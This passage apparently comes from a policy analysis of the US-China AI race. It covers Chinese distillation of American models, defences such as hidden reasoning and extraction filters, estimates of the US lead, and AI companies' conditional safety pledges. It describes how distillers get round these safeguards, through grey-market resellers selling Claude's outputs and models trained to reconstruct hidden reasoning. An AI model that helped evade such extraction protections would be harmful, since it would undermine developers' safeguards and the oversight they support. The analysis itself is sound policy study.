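Other estimates are similar but not much better founded. IFP's report says stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, but it credits the figure to a US industry estimate, so it comes from companies with an interest in blaming copiers. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. An effect of anywhere from two to seven months seems compatible with the evidence. The split between copying and invention matters because, if the Americans slowed down, a Chinese developer would keep its own inventions but gradually run out of new things to copy.

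### Accusations and denials

The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models is stronger than the evidence on how much it helps them. In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described distillation campaigns they had detected. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic's description was the most detailed. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and counted more than 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts. ChinaTalk notes that MiniMax was responsible for roughly 13 million of those exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps.

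In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected over 151 million of them in a campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks, and Xiaomi gathered its own customers' coding sessions. The total is eleven times the February figure, but better detection may explain part of the increase. The figures depend on Anthropic's judgement of who was behind each account, and Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation.

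Several Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, but published no proof. Moonshot replied that it had released K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, too soon to have trained such a model on it. The blogger ignacyrusz, who recounts the exchange in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, still finds it plausible that K3 learned from Claude's outputs. Moonshot's reply is a good answer to the charge about Fable 5, but it doesn't cover earlier Claude models. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded" (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

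Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of copying, although people often cite it as proof. The internet contains a lot of text that those chatbots wrote, and a model could have learned to do this from that text.

Others in China defend distillation. In August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical magazine, called it a legitimate technique that keeps AI development open to the whole world, AI Under Heaven reports. A memo from Fudan University (2026) argues that the American position is meant to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. According to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers think distillation is unethical, since American companies built their own models on text they took from the internet for free.

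### Will the new defences work?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part for training another model. They also use automatic filters to spot extraction attempts, and Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and that they may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

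The 90–99% figure may overstate the drop, because Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, and a distiller that found a better disguise would look like one that had stopped. Even a real cut of this size might leave enough messages to be useful. The September figures work out to about 36 million messages a month. At a tenth of that rate, it would take about a week to collect as many messages as there were examples in DeepSeek's experiment, and at a hundredth, a little over two months. Collecting equally useful data would take longer, because a message is less useful than a complete worked solution, especially with the reasoning hidden.

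Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards, and ChinaTalk describes several that already exist. Chinese resellers on a grey market offer access to Claude through other countries, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly.

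Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skills. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer has to see those actions. A Chinese developer can train its model on the actions, check the resulting code by running it, and then continue training with its own reinforcement learning. Chinese developers seem to have copied the most in coding, and they are closest to the Americans there. Coding is also the skill that matters most for building the next generation of AI.

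RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues more generally that technical defences probably wouldn't remove the incentive to distil, even if they made distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse, so the government might need to use broader policies. That seems right for a company that would otherwise have to pay for all of the leader's research. But a defence can slow followers down without deterring them. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek was struggling with the new restrictions by November, although the limits on renting chips took effect at about the same time, so it will be hard to separate their effects.

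### Can a copier overtake?

Some Chinese executives think copying will keep them in second place. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, told his AI staff in July 2026 not to distil any other company's models. LatePost, a Chinese technology outlet, paraphrased him as saying that distillation would "at best, allow us to continually close the gap", and that truly surpassing Claude this way would be difficult. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, had similarly warned two years earlier that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality.

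ByteDance may also have wanted to avoid angering the White House, as The Information reported, according to AI Under Heaven. The ban was a smaller change than it sounds, since ByteDance had already forbidden distilling closed models in 2023, after earlier distilling from OpenAI's products. Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind without distillation. This supports the view that copying is valuable, but the older ban makes it hard to say how much ByteDance lost by the new one.

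The idea that a copier can't overtake combines a claim about distillation with a claim about resources, and the first is only partly true. A model trained only to imitate another has no obvious way to learn what the other can't do, but its developer can improve a copied skill with its own reinforcement learning, or copy different skills from different American models. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation also gives a developer a better starting point for building its next models, especially as AI does more of the research.

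The claim about resources is stronger. To get ahead, a developer has to make its own discoveries, which takes many experiments and therefore many chips. ChinaTalk notes that Anson Ho of Epoch sees little reason to expect developers with little compute to find better methods faster than developers with plenty. A shortage of chips encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek's inventions show that a developer with fewer chips can sometimes find a better method first. But American companies can adopt a published invention and run it on many more chips.

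The record so far mostly supports Ho's view. No Chinese model has led Epoch's index since 2023, though some have led on narrower measures, as when Kimi K3 debuted at the top of Arena's coding leaderboard. But these comparisons all come from a period when American developers were advancing as fast as they could, so a follower had to advance faster to pass them. If the leaders stopped, a follower would only have to keep advancing. The Soviet Union experienced both situations. It copied American computer chips for decades without catching up, because American companies kept improving them. Its biologists also followed American work, but they overtook the United States in germ weapons after Nixon ended the American programme.

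AI that can do AI research might make copying either more or less useful. If a Chinese developer distilled a model that could improve itself, it might never need to copy again. But Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese developers suspect self-improvement would require sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. Distillers would also need the chips to run it.

ByteDance is therefore an important exception among Chinese developers. Its other businesses earn enough for it to offer inferior models while it learns to do without American ones. Some of its Chinese rivals can't afford to do this. If ByteDance keeps to its ban, it will be further behind for a while than rivals that distil, but it would lose less than they would if American developers stopped releasing models to copy.

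## Estimates of what happens if the United States slows alone

The American government could slow its AI developers without waiting for China to agree. It could limit the computing power they use or the research they hand over to AI, make them hold finished models back for longer, or stop them from training frontier models altogether. ChinaTalk's analysis of December 2026 concludes that the United States could probably limit these inputs or delay releases on its own and stay ahead. A full halt would reduce the lead much more, because American developers would stop advancing while their rivals continued.

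### Limits on compute

Capability grows with multiples of compute, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than the size of the cut suggests. Chinese developers also lack the chips they would need to take advantage of a US slowdown. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on inputs to erase a sizable part of the US lead, but probably not all of it.

A rough calculation made for this reference tests that conclusion. By the figures in the previous section, a 16-fold advantage in compute gives American developers a 13-month lead, but drafting lets Chinese developers close half of it, which leaves 6.5 months. Each halving of American compute then shortens the lead by about 3.25 months. Giving up half of the compute would therefore leave about half of the remaining lead, and giving up three quarters would leave none.

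This assumes that drafting stays worth 6.5 months however small the lead becomes, which can't be right, because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy. If drafting instead always closes half of the gap that compute creates, the United States loses only half as much:

| Compute the Americans keep | Their advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting stays worth 6.5 months | Lead if drafting always closes half the gap |
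|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Three quarters | 12 times | 11.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

The answer is probably between the last two columns. On these figures, ChinaTalk's conclusion holds for a cut of one half but looks doubtful for one of three quarters.

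However, a halving delays the American frontier by 3.25 months and shortens the American lead by 1.6 to 3.25 months, so the United States gets only one to two months of delay for each month of lead it loses.

How much time a doubling of compute is worth is uncertain. If training methods improve tenfold each year, as some estimates suggest, halving their compute would set the Americans back only about 2.2 months, and giving up three quarters of it would still leave them about two months ahead. But Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, takes a tenfold advantage in compute to be worth one to two years. Halving compute would then set the Americans back between 3.6 and 7.2 months, and 7.2 months is more than their whole lead.

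A freeze on American compute could eventually reduce the US lead more than a deep one-time cut, even if the freeze looks mild at first. If American developers gave up half of their compute and then added chips as fast as their Chinese rivals, they would lose ground only once. If they froze their compute, they would lose another 3.25 months of their lead every time Chinese compute doubled. On Epoch's central projection, the compute behind the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or 2.2 doublings. If Chinese compute grew at that rate, a freeze would shrink the American lead by about seven months a year, and a 6.5-month lead would be gone in about eleven months.

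### How chip controls could pay for a slowdown

The US government can also protect the lead by reducing Chinese developers' compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented access to data centres abroad supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips supply a further fifth, as quoted in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. At 3.25 months for each halving of compute, losing the rented compute would set Chinese developers back by about 1.3 months. Losing the smuggled chips as well would set them back by 2.8 months in total, nearly enough to offset a halving of American compute. The loss would be smaller at first, because smuggled chips already in China would keep working.

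Even without a US slowdown, Chinese companies face new limits on renting computing power under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and the department will decide case by case. Zhipu's next flagship model, originally expected in November, is behind schedule, and one source told Reuters that the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

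The rule will hurt some companies much more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have probably built up large stocks of Nvidia chips, though Tencent's president has warned of slower training. The smaller developers don't make a profit, and Mint reports that they have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Chinese companies might limit the harm by renting computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan. A large number of Nvidia's H200 chips are also said to be in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in gradually.

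Chinese chips won't make up for a shortage of foreign ones soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But a developer short of foreign chips can still get close to the frontier. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a very large model without Nvidia, on 50,000 Huawei chips. He estimates that the model is a few months behind the best American ones. The gap may be larger, because scores on public tests tend to overstate how good Chinese models are.

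### Longer delays before release

A release delay lets developers train as fast as they like but makes them wait longer to release each new model while they test it. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as slowing down, since capabilities grow as fast as before, but says American regulation seems to be moving toward such delays.

If drafting is worth about six months to Chinese developers, and American companies hold every model back six months longer than they do now, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The newest American model on sale and the best Chinese model would then both be about six months behind where they would have been, so the public gap would hardly change. Meanwhile, American companies would keep working with newer models internally. ChinaTalk therefore expects a delay to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

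The size of that effect depends on how quickly followers can match a release. If ChinaTalk is right to add two months for models not yet on sale, Chinese developers are already about nine months behind the true frontier. If releases were delayed by six more months, models would be eight months old when they went on sale. A Chinese developer that matched each delayed release four months later, the shortest gap Epoch AI has recorded, would then be twelve months behind the true frontier.

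The benefit wouldn't come immediately. For the first six months, Chinese developers could still copy the American models already on sale. No new American models would appear in that time, so the gap between the two countries' public models would shrink. A government that judged the policy by public leaderboards might abandon it just as it was starting to work.

A delay also does nothing to stop theft, and little to stop researchers from taking ideas to new jobs or sharing them with friends at other companies. ChinaTalk accepts that a delay would cost the developers money but doubts that the lost revenue would necessarily go to Chinese companies. Anthropic's experience with Mythos seems to suggest otherwise, since Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of its lead by holding it back. But Anthropic held back alone while its American competitors carried on, whereas a national rule would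 apply to them as well.

Delaying a model's release gives the company time to find out whether the model would help criminals before they can use it. The delay doesn't reduce the risk that a model does harm inside the company, and may raise it, because the company will use more powerful models for longer before outsiders can examine them.

Combining a delay with a limit on compute could leave the American lead unchanged. If American developers halved their compute, they would be 9.75 months ahead before accounting for drafting. If longer delays also cut the value of drafting from 6.5 months to 3.25, the lead would still be 6.5 months, and the American frontier would be 3.25 months later than it would have been. No one has tested whether delays would reduce drafting that much, but this is the strongest argument that the United States could slow down alone.

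### A full halt, up to the last American model

In a full halt, every American developer stops training frontier models but keeps selling the ones it has. The American lead then shrinks if Chinese developers make any progress, regardless of what happens to drafting.

A halt also makes copying easier. Epoch AI points out that even a company that knew at once how to reproduce a rival's new model would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the rival moved further ahead. If the rival were halted, a Chinese developer could query the same American model for as long as it liked, train its own model on the answers, find the weaknesses and try again.

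Copying a leading model's outputs might not be enough to match it. When DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on the outputs of its own R1 model, the largest Qwen version scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. On a set of hard science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1, and the smaller Qwen versions did worse on both. Epoch thinks developers with little compute will probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Several Chinese developers already do this, so the remaining gap should delay them but not stop them.

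How long Chinese developers would take to draw level depends partly on how far behind they are now. Epoch AI has measured gaps of four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese equivalents appear roughly four to six months after a new American model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. The agency also thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap.

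Chinese developers would probably match the last American model between six and eighteen months after the halt began, though four months is possible. If they kept up their present speed, a reasonable central range would be six to nine months. If the new chip rules halved their speed, it would be twelve to eighteen.

These figures are for the last model that American developers released. If they had a better model when they stopped and did not release it, nobody could distil it. Chinese developers would have to close the remaining gap, perhaps two months, by their own efforts or by stealing the model.

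A long halt would also put more companies at the frontier. Graylin counts 10 or 12 near-frontier models in China, and most of their developers might eventually reach the frontier if it stopped moving. These developers are already in the race, so they would not be new entrants. The chip rules could bankrupt the smaller ones before they catch up.

### Past the last American model

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison fits an American slowdown reasonably well, but not a halt. A skier sinks when the boat stops, whereas Chinese developers would still have their chips, their researchers and a copy of everything they had learned.

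Once rivals caught up, they would need to make their own discoveries, though Epoch AI thinks catching up makes it easier to get ahead later.

The 6.5-month estimate is of how much further behind Chinese developers would be without drafting, not how fast they would progress on their own. A developer can be months behind the leader and still be progressing just as fast. So even if drafting matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, losing it might not slow Chinese developers for long.

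By the same figures, Chinese developers might stall for a while. They would match the last American model after 6.5 months with drafting, or after 13 months with only their own compute and methods. In between, they would have a model better than they could have built by themselves, and might find it hard to improve. At one extreme, a copied model is no use as a foundation, and they stay level with the Americans until the thirteenth month. At the other, it is as good a foundation as a model of their own, and they carry on at full speed.

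| Length of the halt | Chinese lead if they stall until month 13 | Chinese lead if they don't stall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None; they are half a month behind | None; they are half a month behind |
| 12 months | None; they are level | 5.5 months |
| 18 months | 5 months | 11.5 months |

A six-month halt has the same result in both cases, so almost all the uncertainty is about halts of about a year or longer. Both columns assume that Chinese developers otherwise continue to advance at their pace since 2023, though a chip shortage could slow them.

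Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. Both forecasts assumed that American companies would keep developing AI, so they are of little use for predicting what would happen if those companies halted.

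The Chinese government could speed up the country's AI development by pooling chips. Using figures from 2024, the AI Futures Project estimated that China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips but DeepSeek had barely 1%. In its scenario, the Chinese government gathers 10% of the world's chips into a single national project. That is ten times DeepSeek's share, and at 3.25 months per doubling, the increase would be worth nearly eleven months. Other Chinese companies have more chips than DeepSeek, so the gain for the country's best developer would be smaller. Pooling could still help China more than distillation does.

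A halt is less likely to send American chips to Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next. Chips no longer used to train frontier models would therefore have plenty of American buyers.

China might not try to race ahead if the United States halted. Graylin says that only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American ambition to build AI that can do most of what people can. The government is more concerned with getting good-enough AI into most of its industries within a few years. These priorities suggest slower Chinese progress at the frontier, but they reflect a time when China seemed unable to take the lead. They could change after an American halt, which would put the lead within reach.

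### The argument that China would win

American officials usually don't distinguish between these slowdowns. When Jake Tapper asked House Speaker Mike Johnson on CNN about regulating AI, Johnson answered that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). A Treasury official likewise said that Americans can't pause because the Chinese won't. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

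Sacks is about right on the size of the lead, and a long enough halt would put China in first place, but it doesn't follow that every safety rule would. Alexander looked at the main American safety bills, which mostly require large developers to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that the tests might cost $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train. People at AI companies told him that the total, including staff time and delays, would be nearer 1% of the training cost. He allows another 1% for possible later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

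A tenfold American advantage would then become about 9.8-fold. If each doubling takes 3.25 months, this would shorten the lead by about three days, or by three to six days on Alexander's own view of what compute is worth. The estimate is based on a few conversations and could easily be several times too low, but even a loss ten times as large would be a month or two at most. It doesn't address objections to a pause, though, because Alexander is estimating the effect of paperwork and testing.

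He also thinks that some rules could do real damage. A 2024 Colorado law required schools, hospitals and other organisations that use AI for decisions to check for discrimination every year and offer people a way to appeal. Such rules don't slow model training, but they may discourage people from using AI, and China hopes to win by using AI in factories and weapons.

A sharper reply to Sacks, from 80,000 Hours, is that his own policy is inconsistent with his argument. If every month counts, the United States should be cutting off Chinese developers' access to American chips, yet as the White House's AI adviser he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. The inconsistency doesn't make him wrong about the lead. But by the figures above, cutting off the rented chips would gain the United States more than a month, compared with a few days from dropping the safety bills.

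Graylin calls the idea that China would race ahead if America slowed down "complete BS". He says China regulates AI more strictly than Europe. Its internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and developers are liable for harm their models cause. This is good evidence that a country can regulate AI and stay close to the frontier. It's weaker evidence that China would match an American slowdown, because the rules deal mainly with propaganda, deepfakes, addictive products and other harms to users, and don't limit how powerful a model can be.

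A one-sided halt might not lead to a closer and more dangerous race. China might slow down too because it depended on American models and chips. It might decide that it no longer needed to hurry. Or it might get so far ahead that it could be careful without risking its lead.

Chinese developers depend on American ones, so a full American halt would slow their catching up but not prevent it. If they slowed down early in the halt and recovered later, most of the delay would also come while models are less dangerous, when it helps less. China's focus on adopting AI gives some reason to hope that it would ease off too, but the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own. A large Chinese lead would remove the pressure of a close race, but only after a period in which the race was close. The world would then rely on the Chinese leadership to use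 the lead for safety, which would reassure few of the Americans who worry about losing to China.

The officials therefore have a good case against a long, one-sided halt but a poor one against modest limits, release delays or safety tests. The two sides also disagree about what is at stake. Trump has said "whoever wins AI, wins". Graylin thinks this is a false idea that leads to bad policy, since even a brilliant AI would need time, data and experiments to discover anything. A lag of a few months would be a commercial setback if Graylin is right, but it could become permanent if Trump is right, most likely through AI taking over AI research.

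### If AI does the research

In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains American developers got from using AI in their research as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. American frontier companies could then widen their lead over Chinese ones even if the ratio of compute stayed the same, because they would have better models and more chips to run them on.

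Chips would also limit how far this could go. The AI Futures Project models a case in which AI multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand, each as good as the best humans. Progress becomes only 25 times faster, because the researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. At that speed, a leader would still make more than 13 years of ordinary progress in 6.5 months. This is an extreme case, and nobody knows whether progress will get anywhere near that fast, but even at a fraction of that speed, Sacks would be right that every month counts.

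A limit on automated research would therefore set the United States back very little today, but later it could eliminate the country's whole lead if Chinese developers automated their research and American developers didn't. Suppose the Americans are 6.5 months ahead and continue at normal speed. If automation made Chinese developers 1.5 times as fast, they would catch up in 13 months. If it made them twice as fast, they would catch up in 6.5 months. They would first need models good enough to do the work and enough chips to run them, so the Americans would have some warning. The US government could use that time to relax the limit or to persuade China to accept the same one.

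If automated researchers found better methods several times faster, the effect of limits on compute would be harder to judge in months. American developers could make up for a halving of their compute in much less than 3.25 months, but each month would contain far more progress, so a small lead in time could still be a large lead in ability. A cut in American compute would also slow the automated researchers, which need chips to run and to test their ideas.

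Delaying releases would help preserve the American lead but make development inside the companies less safe. American developers could spend months using their newest models to build the next generation, while Chinese developers had access to neither the models nor their outputs. The true gap might grow quickly, but through the kind of work that many safety researchers fear most, in which AI systems build more powerful ones out of public view. A delay would reduce that danger only if it also restricted how companies used their models before release.

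The effect of a full halt depends mainly on whether the last American model can already do most AI research. If it can't, Chinese developers who copied it might stall, because they would have to make the next advances mostly by themselves. If it can, a good copy could help them make those advances, and they might not stall at all. Their shortage of chips would still slow them down, but the United States would have stopped just after giving them a very useful research tool. A halt is therefore safer for the American lead before models reach that stage. This counts against a late pause, because models that are close to being dangerous are likely to be good at AI research too.

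## Company pledges that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down when they would hold back, and part of each promise depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's rule depends on how far ahead it is, and OpenAI's depends on whether a rival has proceeded without safeguards. OpenAI also promised earlier that it would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to winning the race, and help it instead.

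### Anthropic's rule: stop while ahead

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The company later described this commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Without those safeguards, Anthropic would therefore have had to pause, whatever other developers were doing. But it could revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments.

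Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. Its main reason was the usual objection to a unilateral pause. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

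Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons, explaining that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's lines, and that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that, because crossing a line could trigger a pause, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

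The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
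- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) sets a high bar for "highly capable". Roughly, AI must be able to replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or automated research must have doubled the pace of AI progress. The promises to delay don't cover a model below that level, even if it is dangerous in other ways. Since April the policy has also included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which allows a pause but doesn't require one. The six-week pretraining delay Anthropic announced in November seems to have been a voluntary step of this kind.

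Anthropic doesn't say how large a significant lead is. If the smallest lead that counts is S months, the L − kP rule gives the longest pause the policy could require:

(L − S)/k

A company six months ahead of a rival moving at full speed would make a surgical pause with a safety margin, stopping for at most four months if S is two and at most one month if S is five.

### OpenAI's rule: relax if a rival has already gone ahead

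OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, starts from a firm requirement. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. OpenAI may lower the requirement in one of these areas if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. It must also meet three conditions:

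- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

In a podcast on slowing AI, Rodriguez (2026) paraphrases this rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," but presents the paraphrase as OpenAI's own words and leaves out the conditions. The conditions matter because if there were only two developers and both followed the rule, each could lower its safeguards only if the other's were already weaker, so neither could go first.

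The conditions work less well once a third developer has released a dangerous system with weak safeguards. Every other company could then weaken its own safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful developer. Each could also argue, perhaps correctly, that its change added little to the existing risk. But if five companies each added one percentage point to the chance of severe harm, the total would rise by up to five points.

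Fortune (2025) reported that the clause on rivals drew criticism when the framework came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment", because it mostly doesn't specify how sure the company has to be that its safeguards work. OpenAI can hardly break a standard that vague, so it might never need the exception for rivals. Its safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient, so rivals can influence an ordinary release decision without any public announcement.

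In its defence, OpenAI says the conditions are there to avoid a race to the bottom. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It did so because its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, not because of anything a rival had done. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the framework to classify the model.

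### The Charter: leave the race and help

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI instead promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building it would become a race with no time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

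Here the follower stops, so the halt reduces the number of players. In the first section's invented example, five developers are 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10 months behind the frontier. If B stops competing and helps A, the number of developers within six months of the frontier falls from three to two, and A's lead over its nearest rival grows from two months to four. If C joins as well, A's lead grows to seven months, leaving no rival within six. A could then pause for seven months instead of two before a rival moving at full speed caught up.

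However, the Charter doesn't require A to use the extra time for safety. B's researchers and chips could just help A reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The promise would work best alongside a rule like Anthropic's, which requires a company with a big lead to use that lead for safety if necessary. If OpenAI stopped competing with Anthropic, that could give Anthropic the lead its rule depends on.

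OpenAI has kept competing and could easily continue without openly breaking its promise, because the promise applies only if OpenAI decides that a rival is careful enough, close enough to AGI, and likely to get there first. According to Rodriguez, one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. That makes the promise's two-year trigger less remote than it was in 2018, although self-improving AI isn't the same as AGI.

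### What the rules predict

Suppose that only two developers matter and both follow the same rule. The leading developer has a model that can do most AI research, but can't yet show that the model is safe. Anthropic would class such a model as "highly capable", and OpenAI would class it as Critical. When the two developers are equally advanced, both are in this position.

| Situation | Anthropic's lead rule | OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's Charter |
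|---|---|---|---|
| The two are level | Neither has to stop | Both stop until they have adequate safeguards | Neither steps aside |
| One leads by six months | The leader stops for a while, if six months is a significant lead | The leader stops until it has adequate safeguards | The follower stops and helps, if it thinks the leader is careful |
| Each thinks the other is ahead | Neither has to stop | Both stop, because suspicion alone doesn't justify an exception | Each offers to help the other, if it thinks the other is careful |

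Anthropic's rule is the only one of the three that both requires a leader to stop and specifies when to give up waiting. But it requires nothing when two developers are level, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, according to the race models. It also fails when a developer is six months ahead but doesn't know it.

OpenAI's framework is the strictest on paper because the size of the lead doesn't matter. A leader that took a long time to build its safeguards would have to let its rival catch up. It could relax its requirements only if the rival then went ahead with weaker safeguards.

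Under the Charter, if two developers each believed the other was ahead, both would offer to stop, and a conversation would settle which should continue. But if neither trusted the other to be careful, both would carry on. Companies founded partly because of disagreements over safety may not trust each other much.

### Why nobody has to go first

Each of these rules makes sense for the company that wrote it. A company with no lead can't slow down without falling behind, and holding back a product does less good when a rival is already selling something just as dangerous. But together the rules can leave every company waiting for another to act first.

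If Anthropic and OpenAI were level, and a careless third developer that had promised nothing were two months behind, Anthropic would have no lead to give up. Its promise to match careful competitors wouldn't apply either, because it holds only when all the relevant competitors are careful. OpenAI would have to stop under its framework, but only until the third developer arrived two months later with weak safeguards. OpenAI would then be allowed to lower its own.

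Even without the careless developer, Anthropic and OpenAI might still race. If both followed Anthropic's policy, each would have to match the other's precautions once it had strong evidence of them. Either could therefore get both to be careful by showing that its own precautions worked. But neither has to go first, so they could just as well both race, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

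A rule that depends on having a lead is harder to trigger when there are more rivals. A leader that is 80% sure its only rival won't match its model soon has fairly good evidence of a lead. With three such rivals, and independent uncertainty about each, the chance that none will match it soon is only about 51%, far short of the "clear evidence" in Anthropic's policy. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the conditions for this pause may seldom be met.

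Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way to slow development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single company from slowing down. OpenAI has since called for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability, partly so that careful companies don't lose out commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

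Despite this pressure, both companies paused some of their work in 2026, though no rule about rivals required it. Their written rules are the minimum they have promised, and they may do more when they would lose little by it or the danger is obvious.

### What a firm pledge would tell rivals

A company that stops under a firm pledge gives everyone else information. If Anthropic had paused under its 2023 policy, governments and rivals would have learned that it had a model it couldn't make safe enough. Under the new policy, if Anthropic keeps going, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it thinks the model is safe or thinks its lead is too small to justify pausing.

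A conditional pledge may also never take effect. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism fits the promise to match careful competitors quite well. It is too strong for the lead rule, which Anthropic might have to follow even if no rival cooperated.

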